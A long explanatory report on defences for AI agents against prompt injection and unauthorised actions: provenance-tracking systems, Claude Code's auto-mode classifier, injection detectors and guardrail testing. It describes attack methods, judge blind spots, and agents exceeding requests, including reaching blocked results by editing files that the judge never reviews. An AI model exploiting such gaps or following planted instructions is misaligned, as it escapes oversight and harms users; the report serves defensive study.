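CaMeL and FIDES without approvals were safe but almost useless here. Trident and FIDES with approvals both depend on a person, and no attack succeeds against either system if that person rejects every request that shows the attacker's action. Trident requested approval about once per run, and fewer than one request in ten showed an attacker's action, so a user could easily get into the habit of approving them. When the testers approved everything, attacks succeeded in 14% to 28% of runs on the three "do what this email says" tasks.

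The bit budgets contributed nothing to these results, because the testers set them too high to take effect. The Trident paper credits the hidden text, the policies and the user's review. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback. Even 24 bits in total allow nearly 17 million sequences of actions, so the proof is little evidence that any given sequence is safe. The guarantee also doesn't cover confidentiality. A Trident run on this benchmark cost between $0.10 and $0.24, compared with at most about $0.05 for an unprotected agent.

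*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes data flow control, a method that lets the agent read everything but checks where the values in each action came from. It stores the agent's tool calls and results as database tables. Suppose a user asks to buy the same T-shirt again, and the agent opens an email during checkout that contains an instruction to buy diet pills. A rule requires the product number to match a T-shirt in the user's order history, so the code blocks the pills. The rule needs only a matching record in an approved source, so it works even though nobody can trace how the model arrived at a number.

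A blocked agent receives a message naming the rule it broke and the sources it may use, and then tries again. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with changing conditions, an agent using Qwen3 235B completed 61% of tasks and no attack succeeded. Compared with no defence, ending the task at the first violation lowered the task completion rate by 36 percentage points, a generic error message lowered it by about 10, and a specific message raised it by 6.5.

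The zero attack rate depends partly on a learned check, however. AgentDyn often puts the planted instruction in the same document as information the agent needs, so a rule can't require that the information come from a clean source. For these cases, Summers and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the text contains instructions to the agent. Another model wrote most of the rules, guided by examples from the same benchmarks. Some rules were too strict, and one of the five models tested completed fewer AgentDojo tasks with the rules than without them.

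### Do the low attack rates survive an informed attacker?

Most of these figures come from attacks that testers wrote without a particular defence in mind. Narisetty and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, because researchers who adapted their attacks to twelve defences based on prompts, training or filters broke most of those defences more than 90% of the time. In June 2026, Narisetty's team proposed a similar test for deterministic defences and reported a first run of it.

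That run tested only Progent, not CaMeL or FIDES. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites. The adapted attack targeted the model that updates Progent's policy and presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. The table shows average attack success over three repeats.

| Suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
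|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adapted attack, which did no better overall than the standard one. But the attack success rate on Slack was not near zero, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27% with Progent on. The adapted attack may also have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. They did not try an automatically optimised attack, or one that used only actions the policy already allowed.

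*Trident* tests the same engine, Progent, on ReplanInject, a harder test in which the planted instruction resembles part of the job. Attacks succeeded in 7% to 42% of runs when the testers approved every policy change. *Trident* also reports attacks on its own system, using an automated search and methods designed against the system's parts. The strongest raised the success rate to 10% if the user approved everything, but every successful attack first had to show the user a request.

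Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, resisted all 909 AgentDojo attacks in the Trident tests, even without a defence. An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is therefore no longer good evidence that a defence works, unless attacks succeed against the same model without it.

### How far hard guarantees now reach

Tracking where data came from can extend hard guarantees to agents that read untrusted content. If the airline's agent reads a hotel's web page, this kind of design can ensure that nothing on the page triggers a cancellation. It works only if the developer controls every tool, knows what each one does and labels every source. None of these conditions holds when an agent clicks on an unfamiliar website.

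For labels to work well, the user's request also has to determine the agent's steps in advance. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the steps depend on what the agent reads. The steps depend on it in 5% of workspace tasks, but in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. A developer can sort a sample of real requests the same way before choosing a design. If most requests determine the steps in advance, labels can protect them with tolerable drawbacks. For the rest, a person or a model has to judge whether an action fits what the user wanted, and the code can only enforce that judgement.

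## Using a model to judge an agent's actions

Rules, sandboxes and data labels can't settle whether an action is acceptable when that depends on what the user meant. Claude Code originally asked the user to decide. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which has a classifier judge these actions instead (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic has published auto mode's design and error rates, and several outside groups have tested it.

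### Why not ask the user?

According to Anthropic, users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when auto mode launched and 97% by August 2026. These rates don't prove that people approve without reading, since most prompts concern harmless commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they seem to examine some requests more closely than others.

Stronger evidence comes from a coding experiment for which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers' own files were not at risk, so developers protecting their own projects might do better.

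A sandbox reduces the number of prompts but needs upkeep. Users can also turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them off. For those users, auto mode adds a check they didn't have. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every command.

### Fixed rules come first

The judge reviews only the actions that fixed rules leave open. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, gives the order:

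1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, block it or require a prompt.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. Edits to sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, still go to the judge.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

For a few commands, such as deleting the user's home directory, Claude Code by default asks the user for approval instead of using the judge. It refuses to run the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

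Some users have rules that allow any Python script, which would let the agent run almost anything without review. Auto mode suspends these broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. A narrow rule can still allow a command with a harmful argument, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends almost every shell command to the judge.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar judge, Auto-review, which reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. It approves around 99% of them, and OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers to fix the sandbox's boundary instead of teaching the judge to approve them.

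### A fast filter and a slower second look

The judge works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and answers with a single token, yes or no. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model gets the same text again, but with a final instruction to reason before deciding. The system can reuse most of its work from the first stage, so the second needs little extra setup.

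One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. The judge compares the command with its block rules, then with the exceptions, and finally with what the user wrote. It should block the command, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

Anthropic instructs the judge to consider what a command does, however the agent packages it. Several commands joined together count as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge must evaluate the script's contents.

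### What the judge reads

At launch, the judge received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's words because the agent could argue for a bad action, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved it. It removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. The judge can often assess an action without them. For example, if a web page tells the agent to send a file of passwords to an unknown address, the judge can block the upload without knowing about the page. A separate detector scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them.

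In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the judge less accurate on cases of overreach. Showing the judge only the tool calls led to the fewest misses, but the judge then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The drawback is that the judge may not know what a command refers to. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 4812, the judge can't tell whose job that is. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in nine models using the same test procedure. Even when the request specified exactly whose jobs the agent could cancel, the judges approved 60% of the cancellations that went beyond it. When the judges also saw the tool results, they approved 4%. But those results contained no planted instructions, so the test can't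 show whether Anthropic's choice is safer overall.

Anthropic has since given the judge more information without showing it raw tool results. The judge now reads the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md. Claude Code checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them and passes the result to the judge. It also checks whether a repository is public before the agent sends code there.

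### Describing what to trust

By default, the judge trusts the project folder and the remote repositories the project already uses. A company can add its own servers, storage and services by describing them in ordinary sentences, as it would to a new engineer. Anthropic recommends starting with the company's code-hosting accounts and main internal services, because they cause the most mistaken blocks. The judge ignores descriptions in the project's own settings files, since an attacker could use a downloaded project's settings to list their own server as trusted.

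Companies can also write block rules and exceptions. Anthropic ranks them as follows:

| Rule | Can an exception override it? | Can a specific request from the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny, such as the built-in rule against data leaks | No | No |
| Soft deny, such as the rule against force-pushing | Yes | Yes |

A user who tells an agent to "force-push this branch" has authorised it to overwrite the shared history of a project's code, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't give that permission. A developer's personal exception can override a company's soft rule. Even a hard deny depends on how a model interprets a sentence. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic therefore tells companies to use a fixed deny rule, which runs before the judge.

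At launch, the default policy included a rule to block pushing code directly to a project's main branch. It now allows such pushes unless they are risky for another reason, such as containing a password.

### What happens after a refusal

When the judge blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than try to get around the block. If the session ended at every block, mistaken blocks would make auto mode useless for long jobs. A judge that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls has about a 55% chance of making at least one mistaken block in a session with 200 such calls, assuming independent errors.

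After the judge refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At launch, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached this limit, since there was nobody to ask. It now blocks the action and lets the agent continue, which avoids losing hours of work but gives a persistent agent more chances to find something the judge will approve. Claude Code also blocks the action if the judge fails to return a verdict.

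A user can clear most blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but the approval has to name the specific danger. For example, permission to force-push must name the branch. Users can also set limits, such as "don't push", which the judge should enforce until the user lifts them. But the judge finds these limits by rereading the conversation, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Fixed deny rules aren't affected by this shortening.

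### How often is the judge wrong?

Anthropic published results from three tests at launch, when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

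The second stage reduces mistaken blocks from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, but it also allows some harmful actions that the filter had caught, including 39 of the 1,000 leaks. Without the second stage, mistaken blocks would probably lead many users to turn auto mode off.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use, but it comes from only 52 actions. If the judge missed 9 of them, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The interval is approximate because 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, which suggests that Anthropic averaged several runs. The sample also includes only actions that an employee rejected or that someone flagged later. It leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and a judge might well miss a larger share of those actions.

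Small numbers of harmful attempts add up quickly at this rate. If an agent proposes five harmful actions and the judge's misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.17)⁵ ≈ 61%.

With a miss rate of 9%, the chance would be 38%, and with 30% it would be 83%.

Misses are unlikely to be independent. If the judge wrongly takes a sentence as permission, that sentence is still there when the agent proposes the next similar action, so the judge will probably make the same mistake again. In the extreme case where the judge approves or blocks all five actions together, the chance of a miss is only 17%, but a miss lets all five through. Retries raise the risk because the judge's verdict can change even when nothing else does. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's judge assess the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

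### Seeing the danger but misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified a dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as consent to a force-push, or treat the user's earlier approval of a similar action as general permission.

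At launch, Anthropic had not found a change to the judge's instructions that fixed this mistake without doing more harm than good. The current requirement that users name the specific danger addresses it. Anthropic's later figures come from different test sets, so they don't show how much the requirement has helped.

In one of those later tests, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context about the environment. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks, but the judge also caught about half of those it had previously missed among the attacks Apollo kept secret from Anthropic.

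Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This supports the case for auto mode, but users choose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the work they do in each.

Trajectory Labs ran another test, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The result is weak evidence about the judge, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on Anthropic's latest models even without checks.

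### When the request is vague

The judge did much worse when researchers made the limits of the user's permission unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files. Each workspace also contained similar items that the agent had to leave alone, such as another person's jobs. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. The 95% interval, from 74% to 87%, accounts for dependence between actions taken in response to the same request.

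Of the 115 actions, 51 never reached the judge. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects, and auto mode allows edits inside the project without review by the judge. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review them through version control, but that doesn't help much if the file controls a live system. Of the actions it did review, the judge allowed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

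Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic counted accidental overreach in ordinary work, while this test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Operators should expect a rate between the two, depending on how precisely people word their requests.

It is also debatable whether all of these count as the judge's mistakes. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues used the same 128 requests to test the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The judges approved between 54% and 93% of unauthorised actions. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but didn't say that it could delete only the user's own files.

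A judge can't apply a rule it hasn't been given. But Anthropic tells its judge to treat everything the user hasn't authorised as unauthorised, so a vague request should lead to a block. Blocking more actions wouldn't have solved the problem, because Claude Code's judge blocked 46% of the unauthorised actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which environment. They gave the judges the same actions again.

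| Product | Unauthorised actions allowed, original request | Same, with limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Same, with limits stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Adding one sentence reduced both kinds of error, which stricter thresholds can't do. A stronger judge model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Misses appeared to fall for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block.

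The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A user's own description would help less. Even with the limits stated, the judges made avoidable mistakes. In one run, Codex's judge rated 30 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but of medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Clear limits helped the agents even more than the judges. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentences, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

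### What a judge covers that rules don't

A judge can assess a command that nobody has listed, because it evaluates the command's likely result as well as its wording. It can also review calls to a newly connected tool before anyone has written rules for that tool.

The main advantage of using a model is that it can compare an action with the user's request. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because it went far beyond the request. A fixed rule banning that role would also stop an administrator who wanted to assign it. In another incident, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A network rule would have allowed this if developers used the same site for work.

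But a judge that reads only commands can't determine what existing code will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. The project's Makefile defines what "clean" does, so the same command could delete the source code. Anthropic's instruction to evaluate scripts helps when the agent wrote the script during the session, but not when the file was already in the project, because the judge never receives its contents.

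Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge instead of Anthropic's model, so 62.7% isn't the error rate of the product as sold. But a better model would have received the same uninformative text.

Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox and records the files it changes, the secrets it reads and the connections it attempts. A judge reads this report and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in judge in Claude Code, the rate of harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper wrongly blocked 2% of matching tasks with harmless tools. The method works only for effects that the sandbox can undo. A sent email can't be recalled, so Caper cuts off the network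 during the trial run. Malicious code could also detect the sandbox and wait until the trial ends to do harm.

### Harm the user seems to have asked for

A judge that checks actions against the user's wishes has little basis for blocking a harmful action when the instruction appears to come from the user, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much agent defences fail to block, similarly found that auto mode allowed every call the testers presented when they put an instruction in the user's message.

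Anthropic's hard deny rule partly addresses this. The judge should now block any attempt to send secrets or code to an outsider, even if the user explicitly asks for it. To run such a command, the user has to leave auto mode or run it by hand. The judge still has to detect the leak, which is harder when an attempt disguises the data or hides a password inside a web address. Because the judge misses some harmful actions, Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

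## How learned guardrails perform in settings they were not built for

Developers can install a learned guardrail almost anywhere text passes through software they control, including in front of tools and websites that nobody has written rules for, but it may not protect the agent well there. For example, Anthropic measured auto mode's error rates on coding work, so those rates are weak evidence about an agent that books hotels. Detectors of injected text show most clearly how much error rates change between settings, because researchers have run many of them on the same material.

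### What a detector reads

The detector that needs the least compute is a small classifier that reads one passage, such as an email or a tool result, before the agent does. Its developers train it on passages labelled as injected or harmless. If its score exceeds a threshold, the software drops the passage or stops the task. The passage is the classifier's only input, and many classifiers read no more than 512 tokens at a time.

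The other design gives a language model both the user's request and the passage, and has it judge whether the passage is an attempt to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for. Suppose an email says "send the signed contract to Dana". An agent that sends the contract has followed an injection if the user asked only for a summary of the email, but has done its job if the user asked it to do whatever the email requires. A classifier that reads only the email can't distinguish these cases because its input is the same in both.

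### Fifteen detectors on unfamiliar tool results

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) re-evaluated fifteen downloadable detectors. Liu took the correct solutions to tasks in AgentDojo and τ-bench (an earlier version of the airline benchmark) and ran their tool calls without a language model. This produced 339 harmless tool results from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled every result that changed as injected. A third test set, BIPIA, which developers often use to compare detectors, contains emails, tables and code answers with planted instructions.

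Harmless results far outnumber injected ones, so the first three columns of figures show the share of injections each detector caught when Liu set its threshold to flag only 1% of harmless items. The last two columns show what happened on AgentDojo without an attack, at the default threshold.

| Detector | Caught, BIPIA | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Harmless results flagged | Harmless tasks stopped |
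|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 95% | 2% | 53% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 57% | 20% | 95% | 10.6% | 28.9% |
| Prismor | 4% | 72% | 15% | 6.5% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10% | 69% | 58% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Wolf Defender | 4% | 74% | 91% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 38% | 82% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A detector's score on one test set did little to predict its score on another. The rank correlation between detectors' scores on BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Between the two agent benchmarks it was 0.28, which could easily be chance with fifteen detectors. Liu cites a 2025 comparison that used BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard detects planted instructions effectively. A developer who relied on that comparison could have chosen a detector that misses 98% of AgentDojo's injections when false alarms are kept to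 a tolerable rate.

The detectors' training data explains much of this. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. These included none of the attacks in Liu's test, but they did include the same kinds of emails and tables. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench's product names, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52% of the results containing those texts and 56% of the results containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help PIGuard detect it inside a product record. Horizon-Labs, in contrast, was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources checked. Only these two detectors have enough public training data for such an audit, so the explanation is less certain for the other thirteen.

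False alarms can make a detector unusable even if nobody attacks the agent. PIGuard gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a tool result that only confirmed a password change. It flagged about three in ten harmless AgentDojo results but stopped six in ten tasks, because a task has three or four results on average and one alarm stops the task. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that reads 50 results per task would hit a false alarm in about 40% of its tasks if errors were independent.

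A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary documents can differ widely from its rate on tool results. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's tool results and 67% of τ-bench's. Qualifire's Sentinel did the opposite, flagging 18% of ordinary text and less than 1% of tool results. Formatting is part of the reason. When Liu removed the web markup from software project descriptions, PIGuard's false alarms on them fell from 24.6% to 5.6%.

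False alarms on one agent benchmark did predict false alarms on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67. This is useful to developers because they can measure false alarms on their own harmless traffic without inventing attacks. The detection figures are less dependable and probably too high, because Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same data used for the test, and the attacks were fixed texts that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

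*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports an even larger drop for one detector in the author's own open-source tool. The detector, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, had a perfect F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) on synthetic data released with the tool. On 50 new business documents, 30 of them with reworded injections, its score was zero. The tool's combined detectors still caught 73% of those injections, which is a reason to use several detectors that work in different ways.

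### Does the user's request help?

Liu also tested two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, giving them both the user's request and each tool result. They caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, again with a 1% false-alarm rate. They did better than most of the small classifiers but worse than the best ones, and each check needs a much larger model. Adding the request to the input of Sheltron, the only classifier that could accept it, reduced its detection on AgentDojo from 20% to 9% and raised its false-alarm rate on τ-bench from 4% to 70%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may not have trained it for it.

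The request may still be useful despite these results. Liu tested only one instruction, on two small, old models, and doesn't report how those models did without the request. The instruction asked about actions, and the Qwen model caught just 1% of the BIPIA attacks that changed how the agent answered the user's question. Yang and colleagues' coding judges made far fewer mistakes once the request stated its limits, which suggests that the request helps mainly when it is precise.

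Nearly every detector failed on injections that ask the agent to do an unrelated but harmless task. Apart from PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA's material, none caught more than 39% of them. These injections matter more for a customer-service agent, which should not be writing someone's homework, than for an agent that makes bank transfers.

### Describing the agent's job in words

A company can avoid retraining a classifier for every agent by writing down what each agent is for. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built this way and run at Uber. It checks each user message and each final answer against the agent's function. For example, it should stop a ride-booking assistant from giving medical advice.

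Uber's team compared several guardrail designs. A classifier fine-tuned on examples from particular agents did well on those agents, but worse on agents it had not seen and whenever an agent's function changed. The paper rates this design "medium" for both accuracy and transfer but gives no figures, so the size of the drop is unknown. The team chose a general language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which receives a plain-language list of permitted functions and answers "allow" or "block" with a single token. The company covers a new agent by writing a new list and keeps the same model.

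The test used 2,000 messages to four imaginary agents, one each for office work, Slack, banking and travel. The hardest cases were requests that would be fine for a different agent, such as a request to the travel assistant for a bank transfer.

| What the model received | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
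| List of permitted functions | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list, revised after errors | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden requests only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Revised list plus forbidden requests | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A list of forbidden requests catches most obvious attacks but few well-formed requests that are outside the agent's scope, because nobody can list every out-of-scope request. Listing what is permitted works much better. Revising the list also improved results on messages the team had not used for the revision, so the gain did not come only from fitting the list to the test.

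However, the team took the correct answers from the same lists it gave the model. The test therefore measures how well the model applies a list and would not reveal a legitimate function that the list omits. Pal and colleagues report that in production the system wrongly blocks under 1% and wrongly allows under 2%, but they don't give the number of cases behind these rates. The chosen model allowed 15% of a separate set of generic attacks on one production agent. A related model allowed 7%, but Uber rejected it because its typical response time was 150 milliseconds, above the limit of 100.

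The system also doesn't inspect the tool calls between the user's message and the final answer, and the team did not test it against instructions planted in documents. These gaps matter for agents with powerful tools.

### Unfamiliar web pages

A guardrail for a browser agent has to deal with sites its developers have never seen. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a page's text, a screenshot and the user's instruction, and to decide whether the page contains an injection. They trained it on about 177,000 examples from 709 web addresses and ten mock platforms, such as email and social media. Then they tested it on 50 other addresses, six other platforms and four existing benchmarks (Popup, EIA, VPI and WASP). The table shows the share of attacks each model caught.

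| Guard | WARD's new pages | Popup | EIA | VPI | WASP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WARD (smaller version) | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WebAgentGuard (larger version) | 85.2% | 76.1% | 84.7% | 78.1% | 58.3% |
| BrowseSafe | 19.4% | 0% | 94.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 9.4% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a guard | 97.4% | 99.7% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |

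WARD's results show that a learned guardrail can transfer well when its training data is varied enough. In an ablation, a version trained only on attacks added to real pages caught 76% of attacks on VPI, and one trained only on the mock platforms caught 81% on Popup. Training on both raised each figure to about 99% or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model, also transferred well, though about one in seven of its alarms on WARD's new pages was false.

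WARD rarely interrupted harmless work. During 802 tasks on the simulated sites of the WebArena benchmark, it flagged 0.26% of steps, and the share of tasks completed fell by about 0.4 percentage points. WebAgentGuard flagged 13% of steps, and task completion fell by nearly 8 points.

WARD's developers produced these results, and they made the first test set with the same process as the training data. One of them, Cao, is also an author of VPI and WebAgentGuard. Popup, EIA and WASP are therefore the more independent tests, and only Popup's results include false alarms. A trial on traffic from outside the group would be more convincing.

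The performance of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 varies widely by setting. VentureBeat reports that it and a second Meta tool together cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. In Liu's test, Prompt Guard 2 alone caught 69% of AgentDojo's injections but almost none of the web attacks in the table. The tests used different thresholds, and Prompt Guard 2 can't read screenshots. Still, a developer who had checked only the AgentDojo results would have expected far better protection for a browser agent.

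### When an attacker can keep trying

Error rates on fixed test sets don't account for attackers who change their approach after failing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers defeated twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

Results since then are mixed. An automated attacker with up to ten attempts per case got past the smaller version of WARD in 5.6% of cases and the larger version in 3.1%. Cao's team had used the same attacker in training, which may have lowered those rates. On 1,700 text tasks outside WARD's usual setting, a different attacker succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD and 92% of the time against two other detectors. Uber's system blocked over 85% of attacks even when the strongest attacking model had the full list of permitted functions. That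 figure may overstate the system's protection, because the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks.

Injection attacks are more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These figures mainly measure how well the agent's own model resists injections, which is not a guardrail in the sense used here.

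If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 9.5%. The measured figure is lower, probably because attacks never succeed in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others, but it is still at least 50 times the single-attempt rate. An attacker can also target many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read one poisoned page and each has a 0.1% chance of following its instructions, about ten will follow them.

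Newer models are better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%, according to TechFeed. These figures can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.7, because they come from a new benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic adopted after its models had nearly saturated the old one. In browser tests covering 129 scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic has since released more models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card has its own section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), so developers are better off checking the figures for the model they use.

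Teams choosing a guardrail should also look for test results from the setting where they will use it. VentureBeat reports that 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

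### Testing a guardrail on one's own traffic

Published error rates transfer poorly, so a developer has to measure a guardrail's error rates in the agent's own setting. The following procedure draws on the methods of Liu and of Uber's team.

1. Sample real traffic. The developer records tool results, messages and proposed actions in exactly the form the guardrail will receive. Uber first runs each new policy in "shadow mode", in which the guardrail gives verdicts but the software doesn't act on them. The developer should count how many whole tasks the false alarms would have stopped, as well as how many items the guardrail flagged.

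2. Find and label the rare harmful cases. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample needs about 60,000 items to include 60 harmful ones. It is quicker to plant attacks in copies of the agent's own data, repeat the same tool calls, and label the results that change. Liu first searched for the planted text instead, but AgentDojo had reformatted it, so the search wrongly labelled one whole class of attacks as harmless. For mistakes without an attacker, Uber has a stronger model judge real messages without knowing the guardrail's verdict. People then settle the disagreements and also check a sample of the agreements, since both models may be wrong. Examples used to improve the guardrail must stay out of the final test, along with their near-duplicates. Even if the guardrail catches all 60 harmful cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 5%.

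3. Set the threshold by the cost of each error. If p is the share of items that are harmful, m the false negative rate and f the false positive rate, the expected cost per item is

   p × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × f × (cost of a mistaken block).

As an invented example, suppose one item in 1,000 is harmful and each mistaken block costs $2 of staff time. With a high threshold, the guardrail misses 30% of harmful items and blocks 1% of harmless ones, while a low threshold changes both rates to 10%. If a miss costs $500, the high threshold is cheaper, at about $170 per 1,000 items compared with $250. The low threshold becomes cheaper if a miss costs $2,000, at about $400 compared with $620. Where a miss could be catastrophic, no threshold is good enough, and the action needs a fixed limit or a person's approval.

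4. Give the attacker several attempts. The testers should learn whether each attempt was blocked and be free to change the next one. The result to report is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. In an older test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment but reported the share of individual attacks that worked, which is usually a smaller number. The number of attempts should reflect how often a real attacker could try before someone noticed.

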